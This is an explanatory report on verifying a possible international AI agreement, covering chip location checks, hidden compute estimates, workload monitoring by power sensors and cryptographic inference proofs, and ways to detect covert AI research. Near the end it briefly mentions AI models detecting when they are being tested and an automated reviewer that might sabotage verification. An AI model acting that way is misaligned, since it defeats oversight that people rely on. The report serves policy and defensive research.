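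The security of the chips themselves may be the hardest problem. Companies have often put performance and release dates ahead of security, and outsiders with small budgets have broken the resulting protections. In 2020, researchers led by a graduate student defeated a highly certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, so a serious one might force owners to replace their chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Technicians could avoid this expense by adding taps and sensors to existing machines, but small margins of error might require one device per chip, so millions would have to be produced and installed.

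As of early 2025, most of these problems had received little or no research. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one prominent family of devices that would monitor AI chips. Drawing on published research, their own analysis and 18 expert interviews, they judged that states could "eventually" verify compliance. They outlined a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but few of those solutions have been built or tested against a serious opponent.

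### Asking a chip where it is

Remote location checks could make a registry cheaper to maintain. The version with the most support measures how quickly a chip answers a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it would work. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light,

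distance to chip ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply arrives 20 milliseconds after a message is sent to it, the chip is at most 3,000 kilometers from the sender. That limit assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in real networks are slower, so the chip is probably much closer. A slow reply doesn't show that a chip is far away, since congestion also delays messages from nearby chips. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because GPS signals don't get through the walls of data centers and are easy to fake.

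CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026, assesses location checks as a way to enforce American export controls. The study compares physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria.

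The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario, but this result depends on the simulation's assumptions. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted, because investigators know only about the cases they have detected.

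CSET describes the overall cost of location checks as "feasible but non-trivial". The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was more optimistic in an early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, expecting a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

CSET is also cautious about the benefits. Location checks would give investigators leads by flagging chips that are not where they should be, and they would make smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says this might lead some smugglers to give up, but that it is impossible to know how many. The study concludes that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

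CSET therefore recommends combining timed signals with physical inspections to follow up leads. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party would run the servers. Companies could at first choose any method that meets the four criteria, and the US Commerce Department could make one compulsory after a trial period.

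Whether chipmakers can do this at all is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account. If Foster is right, the main obstacle to a basic version of tracking is commercial or political.

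Basic location checks would do less for an international AI agreement than for export controls. An export officer mainly wants to know whether a chip is in the wrong country, which a rough location can often settle. An inspector looking for hidden hardware may need to know whether a chip is in a declared building or an undeclared one in the same country. The inspector also faces a different opponent. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government has physical possession of the chips, so the checks are only as good as the protection of the secret key that proves each chip's identity. They expected new chips with sufficiently secure location checks to take at least two years to develop. A separate security device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install, but technicians would have to find the chips first.

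### How much could stay hidden?

Nobody has measured how much computing power a state could hide under an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. The published figures are judgments, and the most detailed come from a scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). It sets out what its six authors think governments should do about superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, delay superintelligence until 2040, and make AI research public. The authors recommend this plan and treat the consequences that follow from it as predictions.

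They expect some cheating. One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research and development. The project would have 0.25 percent of the world's compute, so inspectors could account for 99.7 percent of all AI chips and still miss the entire project.

The team thinks inspectors would very likely detect a project of that size at some point, but is less sure of this than of its other claims about covert projects. By 2040, the scenario's authorities are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have much better lie detectors and ways to verify AI activity without exposing secrets. Their confidence depends on technology that hasn't been developed yet. In *additional research for plan a*, the team acknowledges substantial remaining uncertainty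 about covert projects and says its members had different intuitions about them.

A member of the MIRI team that drafted a proposed halt to superintelligence development has guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, while stressing that nobody knows. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s would need about a month to train one of the most powerful models of 2024. If 500,000 could work together at the same rate per chip, they would need about 14 hours.

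The amount left unfound usually matters more than the share found because a training run requires a certain quantity of compute, whatever fraction of the world's supply that happens to be. The quantity left over is

unfound compute = total compute × (1 − share found)

If inspectors find 99 percent of 20 million H100-equivalents, 200,000 remain unaccounted for. With a stock of 200 million, the same success rate leaves 2 million. To leave no more than 100,000, inspectors would have to find 99.5 percent of the smaller stock and 99.95 percent of the larger one. An agreement that begins while the stock is small, or that limits the production of new chips, lowers the percentage inspectors have to find.

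The covert project's share of the world's chips does matter if the danger comes from having the most capable AI, rather than AI above some fixed level of capability. Developers with more compute can usually build better models from the same methods, so a covert project with 0.25 percent of the world's chips should be well behind the open ones. The AI Futures Project relies on this argument when it predicts that the covert project would progress slowly. The argument would be less reassuring under a complete halt, because the open projects would stop improving while the covert one caught up.

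Some readers of *AI 2040* think the scenario makes covert projects too threatening. They argue that a project that could not buy new chips would be stuck with an aging stock. Even if it built a smarter AI, it would probably need to build factories, robots and more data centers to gain a decisive advantage, and other countries would notice. Other readers think the plan leaves the world more exposed to covert projects than dismantling AI hardware would. All AI research is public under the plan, so a covert project could use every published improvement to get more out of the same hidden chips each year.

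The team accepts that better methods would leak and that a covert project could copy them. This is one of the main reasons it wants the open projects to advance more by adding compute, which a covert project cannot copy, and less through new algorithms.

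## Can inspectors tell what a known data center is computing?

A count of chips limits what a data center could have computed. To learn what it did compute, inspectors need records or measurements from the time when the chips were running. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave an early technical design for collecting them, and later proposals still use its main parts. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.)

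### Records, random samples and recomputation

Shavit's scheme has a "Prover", who owns the chips, and a "Verifier", who wants to know whether the Prover has broken a rule about training. They could be a company and its government, or two rival states. Shavit assumes that the Prover might cheat, but only if it can still appear to comply.

Under the scheme, software built into the chip occasionally saves a copy of whatever part of a model's weights is in memory. Training keeps changing the weights, so each copy, or snapshot, identifies one moment in one training run. The owner also keeps a transcript of every run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

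Inspectors later read the snapshots from a random sample of chips and ask the owner for the transcript that explains each one. Because an owner could invent a transcript, the two sides check it by repeating the training it describes and seeing whether the result matches the snapshot. They may need to repeat only part of the run. For example, if a transcript contains 1,000 evenly spaced versions of the weights, repeating ten of the intervals between them takes about 1 percent of the original computation.

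To keep its data and weights private, the owner gives inspectors hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Changing a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The owner can therefore commit to a set of records without revealing them, and inspectors will notice if it alters them later.

Inspectors could learn much more from a verified transcript than from a count of chips. Shavit's examples include total training compute, whether the data contained code for cyberattacks, how much of the training used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and how well the finished model performs on tests. An agreement could limit any of these or a combination of them.

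Random sampling keeps the cost of inspection down. If a fraction p of the records would reveal a violation, and inspectors check n of them independently, then

P(finding at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 record in 100 reveals a violation, 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding one. The arithmetic is the same as for missing chips, except that the share of records revealing a violation depends on how long it lasts as well as how many chips it uses. Suppose a violator uses 1 percent of its chips for one month, and inspectors sample evenly from the last three months of records. Then 1 record in 300 comes from the violation, and inspectors need about 900 checks for the same 95 percent chance. Smaller and shorter violations take more checks to catch, but they also achieve less.

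The formula also assumes that a check never gives the wrong answer. If hardware faults caused 1 honest record in 1,000 to fail to match, inspectors who checked 300 records from a fully compliant owner would have a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one mismatch. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a newer design, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if one side treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if both sides routinely excused mismatches as faults, cheating would be less risky. The draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or malice.

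When inspectors rerun a model on the same input, the results can differ slightly even if nothing is broken, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the order of the arithmetic can depend on what else they are processing. Inspectors must either accept approximate matches or require software that makes the results exactly repeatable, which can slow the machines down.

Like the registry checks, this sampling can't detect chips missing from the inspectors' list, so Shavit also relies on supply-chain monitoring. Older chips are a problem even when inspectors know where they are. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme needs, and Shavit warned that technicians might be unable to add those features later. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design that would work if researchers solved a list of open problems.

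### Collecting records without trusting the chip

*A system overview* proposes collecting evidence from the network cables between machines to avoid the problem of older chips. The goal is a system that technicians can add to existing data centers, in principle using off-the-shelf components.

Network taps would hash the traffic on these cables and send inspectors only the hashes, while the owner kept the underlying data. Inspectors would later pick random stretches of traffic, and the owner would have to load the matching data into a sealed computing environment inside the facility. Software there would rerun the work and release only an answer in a format agreed in advance, such as whether a permitted model produced a certain output.

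Rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chips, so the design has each side rely on hardware it made itself. Separate devices repeat the important calculations and compare results, while guards, cameras and spot checks protect the equipment. The design is meant for the worst case, in which a government and all its companies collude to break the rules.

Even then, the system would not have to make cheating impossible. It would deter a rational cheater if

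P(detection) × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating

This makes the required detection rate partly a political matter. If the penalty for getting caught is twice what a state would gain from cheating, inspectors need a detection rate above 50 percent. If the penalty is only slightly larger than the gain, they need a rate close to 100 percent. If a state expects a secret AI project to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, no available penalty may be large enough to deter it.

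The draft's design goals are monitoring equipment that costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent, and deployment in weeks or months. The author hopes to improve the system through criticism on paper before anyone attacks a version of it in a laboratory.

### Reading a chip's power supply

Inspectors can also measure a chip's electrical current, which gives them evidence independent of the owner's records. Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights, and this step draws power in a distinctive pattern. An outside sensor can therefore help distinguish training from inference.

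Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether the current a chip draws reveals what kind of work it is doing. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models whose recordings it had not been trained on.

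Chips already report their own power use, but through software that the owner controls. An inspector's probe doesn't depend on that software, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that installing one requires physical access to the hardware, and probably continuous monitoring on site.

Their software learned from labeled examples of each kind of work, including training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a method that needs no examples of prohibited work. The operator declares what a chip will do, and a statistical model learns the chip's current patterns from that work alone. A sufficiently different pattern sets off an alarm, so inspectors don't have to predict how someone might break the rules.

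Kimpson recorded the current drawn by a GPU, the type of processor most often used for AI, for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running inference. Only training counted as prohibited. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of short windows of training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

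A delay of seconds is much better than the delay from sampling old records, which may expose a violation only after the run has finished. The false alarms are more of a concern. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the observed rate held for every chip in a cluster of 10,000, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could focus on alarms that many chips raise at once, since a large training run uses many chips. Somebody would have to test how well this works on a real cluster.

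The method also depends on a good recording of the declared work. An incomplete recording causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. A corrupt recording is more dangerous. If the operator trains a model while inspectors record what they believe is permitted work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training and still raise no alarms during declared work, which would leave inspectors with no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

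Inspectors therefore have to know what the chip is computing while they make the recording, which is what they want to use the monitor to find out. They might avoid this problem by running the reference workload themselves under close supervision. That would replace continuous trust in the operator with a shorter period of intensive inspection, but they would still need access.

These experiments are strong evidence that current reveals what type of work an individual chip is doing. But frontier training spreads one model over thousands of chips, and the models Gargiulo and Kulp tested had only 4 to 21 billion weights. If the agreement permits some training, inspectors would also need to know which training run a chip belongs to and how large that run is.

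### Proving which model gave an answer

For inference, inspectors may want to confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer. One way is to recompute the answer. *TOPLOC*, a method presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, reduces this to a fraction of the original computation. It saves small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as the model generates text, and another company can later use them to check whether someone changed the model or the prompt. But the checker needs a copy of the model, which is a problem if its weights are secret.

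A cryptographic proof avoids this. The owner first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to a specific set of weights. For each answer, the owner then produces a proof that those weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Until recently, such proofs took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) puts the best earlier methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

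Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a faster prototype called FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from several universities and other companies. Customers could use proofs of inference to confirm they were getting the model they paid for, and developers could use them to detect tampering. Anthropic says the proofs could also help verify compliance with requirements to slow AI development.

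The prototype works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead per GPU was about 72 times ordinary inference across the test runs, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. This is much lower than an overhead of thousands of times, but still too high for a company to prove every answer it gives.

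Inspectors could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100, so a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes a little over 9 seconds. If an owner had secretly used a different model for 1 percent of its answers, checking 300 randomly chosen requests of this length would expose it about 95 percent of the time, and proving all 300 would take one H100 about 47 minutes. The owner would have to commit to its full list of answers before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen.

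The other time and storage requirements look manageable. Preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes for each model, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

The team also used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove that its protocol has the right properties, including soundness, which means that a dishonest owner has almost no chance of getting a false claim accepted. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system. Someone still has to compare them by hand. For inspectors, the most serious errors would be those in the checking software, because they could let a false proof through.

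A valid proof shows that the declared model produced an answer, but not that the data center did nothing else. To find unlisted work, inspectors would have to compare the compute needed for all the listed answers with what the site's chips could have done over the same period. If the listed answers required only 70 percent of the available chip-hours, the owner would have to account for the other 30 percent. Power sensors could help show whether chips were idle during those hours.

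### Accounting for a whole company's compute

Verified compute allocation disclosures extend this kind of accounting to a whole company. Companies would regularly report how much compute they use for improving AI, safety research, serving customers and other purposes, and outside auditors would check the reports. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's case for them.

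The AI Futures Project wants frontier companies to start "pacing", or deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland argues that almost any pacing rule short of switching off the chips requires these disclosures, even if the rule never mentions compute. Suppose a company promises to wait before using a new model internally. Auditors can confirm this only if they know what all the company's chips are doing, because otherwise the model could be running on chips they don't monitor. So they have to check that the compute they can see is used as reported, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland describes the group's confidence in these arguments as "medium".

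Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how the disclosures would work in four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in a database, with details such as who started it, how many GPU-hours it used, which model it ran, and the code or data involved.
2. Staff and AI tools classify each workload by whether it helps to make AI more capable. They convert different chips into a common unit and estimate how much compute was idle.
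3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In their example of a company that is not pacing, 66 percent of compute goes to improving capabilities, including a small share that serves customers but also feeds back into training. With pacing, compute for improving capabilities falls to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. The company could therefore earn money from its chips while slowing its research.

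The classification in step 2 is partly a matter of judgment. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is difficult and that many cases are borderline. Auditors can't settle these cases with a power sensor, because a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment may run nearly the same code. They would need to look at the projects themselves.

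Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. That figure is an estimate, not the result of an audit.

If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, the importance of the error depends on the limit. A company allowed to use 20 percent of its compute on capabilities might really be using 26 percent, almost a third more than the limit. If the limit were 10 percent, the same error would let the company exceed it by 60 percent. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the margin of error could also hide 60,000 of them, enough to train one of the most powerful models of 2024 in about five days at the rate assumed earlier. An error of 6 percent might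 still be quite good for slowing an entire industry, but it would not be good enough to rule out a secret training run of that size.

The scheme also relies on institutions that work better within a country than between rivals. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures through channels that punish misreporting, such as financial filings. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures carefully to avoid making false statements. A government organizing the deception itself would not have to fear its own regulators. *A system overview* argues that even accurate totals would not be enough between rival states, because the share of compute used for training reveals little about which models are running or why. Its design therefore collects evidence on each workload.

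### Inference first, or training too?

Researchers disagree about which kind of computation to verify first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, describes growing interest in starting with inference, where inspectors would confirm that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later. Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into inference alone, but does not dismiss that work or recommend an immediate switch to training.

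Inference is technically easier to verify than training. The model stays fixed during inference, so its owner can commit to the weights once and then prove or recompute short, separate answers. In training, the weights change at every step, and each step depends on all the earlier ones. A rule against all training at monitored sites is also relatively simple to check, because inspectors only have to establish that no training is happening, which is roughly what Kimpson's experiment tested. They don't have to decide whether a particular run is too large.

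*AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of discussions among verification researchers, concludes that one kind of inference check, proving which version of a model is running, looks feasible with current methods and useful to businesses. Such proof would let a customer or auditor confirm that a company is running the same model that outside experts evaluated. Companies might therefore pay to develop some of the technology before any treaty exists.

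The drawback is that inference-only verification suits an agreement to stop training. Lui points out that training verification is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue within agreed limits. Governments that want to slow AI development without stopping it would need inspectors to measure training runs as well as detect them. If researchers have worked only on inference verification, a complete pause may be the only rule negotiators can verify.

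Companies also use inference for research, such as to run coding agents, evaluate models and generate the practice attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning. Confirming that a data center runs only permitted models therefore does not show that its owner has stopped improving AI. Lifland worries about a related problem, in which developers delay training but keep improving their methods. The unused improvements could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, or other developers could steal them.

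Verifying inference first makes sense technically because the evidence for it is further along, but it is less convincing as a complete plan for an agreement. It would cover only part of the work that makes AI more capable.

### What inspectors could use today

Researchers have demonstrated parts of workload verification, but the more complete systems exist mainly as designs.

| Method | Current state | What it still needs |
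|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and training transcripts | Shavit's high-level design | Chips with suitable security features and a reliable way to check transcripts |
| Network taps with sealed recomputation | A working draft | A complete system to build and attack |
| Power sensors | Successful laboratory experiments | Tests on large clusters and trustworthy reference recordings |
| Cryptographic proofs of inference | A working prototype on a large model | Lower costs and a way to find unlisted work |
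| Compute allocation disclosures | A proposed procedure | A measured error rate from adversarial audits |

Products already on the market could help with some checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models and found that 15 rest on technology in commercial use. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited ability to evade the controls. Ansari rated none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state. A national regulator could therefore start with existing tools, but inspectors from a rival power would need much stronger ones.

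*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville), argues that a pause on training agreed today would probably require countries to shut data centers down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better verification would let countries turn them back on for permitted work. By this reasoning, workload verification mainly reduces what countries would have to give up under an agreement. Without it, inspectors could still fall back on a shutdown at a known site, but governments would lose the site's ordinary services as well as its frontier training.

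The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has called for a fully verifiable test data center. Researchers could use it to run taps, sensors and recomputation together on many chips, measure false alarms under a normal workload, and invite skilled teams to try to defeat the system. Experiments on single GPUs cannot show how often thousands of sensors would give conflicting readings, or how long inspectors would take to decide whether a mismatch was a fault or a violation.

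## Can hidden AI research be detected?

Workload checks can't detect someone looking for better training methods on a few hidden chips. Scher cataloged 28 mechanisms that might help governments verify a ban on such research, and describes the catalog as early work. It draws on precedents from other fields and on how AI researchers work, but no such ban exists, so nobody has tested the mechanisms against people violating one.

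### Why a treaty would limit research as well as chips

Scher takes the rules to be verified from a draft treaty published with colleagues in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at the training rate assumed earlier, would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

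Limits on compute would gradually become less effective if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates as high as sixtyfold. After five years at the threefold rate, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters, eventually including home computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

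Progress also comes in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Another such jump might give inspectors little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly affect it.

The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This would include research on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would stay legal. An international body would divide the restricted research into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research.

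Scher deliberately leaves open where to draw the line between permitted and prohibited research. This makes the mechanisms harder to judge, because inspectors can't recognize a violation until someone has defined one, and a method invented for a permitted purpose may also improve general-purpose models. Under one proposed mechanism, researchers at high-risk organizations would register their plans in advance. If prohibited work went ahead anyway, either the reviewers had misclassified it or the researchers had evaded registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. Reviewers would still have to predict what the research might lead to, which Scher acknowledges is difficult.

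### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret program with good security and its own undeclared data centers. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, though these companies are generally law-abiding and well known to inspectors. Academics or small groups might continue prohibited research, perhaps for ideological reasons, but Scher expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

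Scher guesses that making frontier AI research a crime would reduce total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. A ban would probably do least to stop a secret state program, because its staff would be following their government's orders.

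The 28 mechanisms fall into four groups according to their target.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to talk or leave traces |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of research plans | Inspectors must already know the organization |
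| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods, monitoring of inference | Hidden chips escape it |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping algorithms, data and AI systems that can do research from spreading | It delays violators without exposing them |

Five of the 28, including everything in the last group, are preventive or supporting measures that would not themselves produce evidence of a violation.

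### Finding a project nobody has declared

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. One possible model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would probably never pay a fine, so the treaty's members would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which may matter more than money to someone exposing their own government. The draft treaty includes asylum and would void any confidentiality agreement that stopped people from reporting violations.

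Insiders are less likely to expose a small project. Suppose each member of a project independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. A team of 200 would have an 87 percent chance of exposure that year, but a team of ten only about 10 percent. Scher and colleagues likewise expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large effort with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

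Intelligence agencies can watch known researchers and organizations by intercepting communications, talking to people close to them, and looking for payments that suggest chip rentals or recruitment. To find an unknown project, they must first work out who might be running one. Some violators would make this easy by publishing results or organizing events. The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and Scher thinks inspectors could do the same with AI papers. That should help find ideologically motivated academics, but not a disciplined state program, which would publish nothing.

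The search is easier because few people can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues give several estimates of how many people inspectors might need to consider.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
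| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The 5,000 figure is fairly well grounded. Scher and colleagues added up the people credited on six leading models, which came to 2,708, and then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that don't publish enough detail. The evidence for "hundreds" is weaker. It includes an interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

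Under the draft, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, explain the rules to them and penalize violations. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to do restricted work or now do similar work, and would track where they worked. The researchers' home governments could supervise the interviews. If several specialists left known jobs at about the same time, investigators would have a reason to ask where they had gone.

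Scher suggests adding polygraphs to interviews and funding research on better lie detection, because even a weak signal can help investigators decide where to look next. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. This approach works better for a short list of suspects than for a whole profession. If a test wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people, screening 5,000 company staff would produce about 250 false suspects, and screening 70,000 conference attendees about 3,500.

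Once investigators have a lead, they could search offices, files and computers. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so a project that has run for some time probably has a paper trail. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets member states demand short-notice inspections that the host cannot refuse, although none has yet demanded one. The MIRI draft is weaker because it requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

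### Watching known laboratories

Inspectors have more options at a laboratory they know about. They could station auditors there full-time, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. They could also require monitoring software on work devices, or have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no prohibited research is under way. Such statements are cheap, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent violator.

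For declared organizations, Scher prefers automated methods, especially code review. An AI system would search each organization's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, for prohibited work. It would report to inspectors only what they needed to know, for example that a program contained a new training algorithm, without showing them the program. A human would see the material only if the system raised an alarm.

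Companies already use AI to review code for bugs, so part of the technology exists. It is harder to prove to a foreign inspector that the laboratory submitted all its code and that the right review took place every time. The reviewing system must also be competent and resistant to manipulation, and it must not sabotage verification.

Scher also describes how the results of hidden research could reveal it. A group that found a better training method using a small secret cluster would want to train a large model to get the full benefit, and under an agreement the largest clusters would very likely be monitored. Anyone training on those clusters would have to submit their code, which inspectors or an automated reviewer would search for unfamiliar methods. The MIRI draft suggests a list of approved methods for the medium-sized training runs it permits. An unexplained new method would be evidence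 of prohibited research, even if inspectors had never found the laboratory.

Inspectors would need a good record of the methods that existed when the agreement began, including companies' trade secrets. Otherwise, they could mistake an old private method for a new one. The check also would not detect a new method used only on hidden chips. But it would make the world's largest clusters much less useful to a covert project, which may be as much as a research check can achieve against a well-hidden team.

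Inspectors could also look for sudden improvements in finished models. If the draft's limits on compute and research were working, capabilities should stop rising, so an unexplained gain would suggest a breach. Scher treats such a gain only as grounds for further investigation, because compute predicts capability poorly and some models can now detect when they are being tested.

Inspectors would need to monitor inference too, since AI systems are doing a growing share of research. Software could scan prompts and outputs for signs of prohibited work, as many companies already do for other kinds of misuse. But a model needs relatively few chips to run, so Scher thinks this check would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster.

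### The danger of watching people

Many research checks intrude on individuals, whereas chip inspections intrude mainly on buildings and businesses. Inspectors might question researchers about their work, track their careers, monitor their computers or try to recruit them in sting operations. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use these powers for political repression, excessive surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Even well-meaning governments could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. Whistleblower programs carry little of this risk, but Scher says other mechanisms would need "extremely careful implementation".

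Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because a superintelligence could give whoever controlled it unrivaled power. They propose narrow legal authority, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison would persuade only readers who think superintelligence may arrive soon, and they don't show that governments would follow the safeguards.

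Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions, and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Scher considers the risk of secret data centers the hardest challenge, because a covert project could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do research. How hard it is to detect hidden research therefore depends partly on how much hardware the research needs.

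### How much hardware does research need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 innovations the developers used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

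The amounts were often tiny. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, and the researchers trained each model on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At the rate assumed earlier, eight H100s could do that much computation in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of splitting a model's memory across many chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s combined.

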